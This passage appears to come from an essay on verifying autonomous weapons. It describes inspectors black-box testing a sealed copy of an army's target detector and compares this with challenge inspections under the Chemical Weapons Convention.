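Inspectors could also test the software without reading it. They would bring their own pictures of tanks, ambulances and people, and the army would run these through a sealed copy of the detector. The inspectors would see only which pictures it flagged. Türkiye's refusal to share source code or training data would not rule this out, because the test needs neither. The army might still be reluctant, since the results would show an enemy what fools the detector. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the sealed copy was the version in the field, which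 they could do by comparing its code with the code on drones they picked at random.

States have accepted intrusive inspections for other weapons, but usually with protection for their computers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member's sites at short notice. The inspected state may still cover sensitive equipment and log off its computer systems. Most of the evidence about an autonomous weapon would be on such systems.
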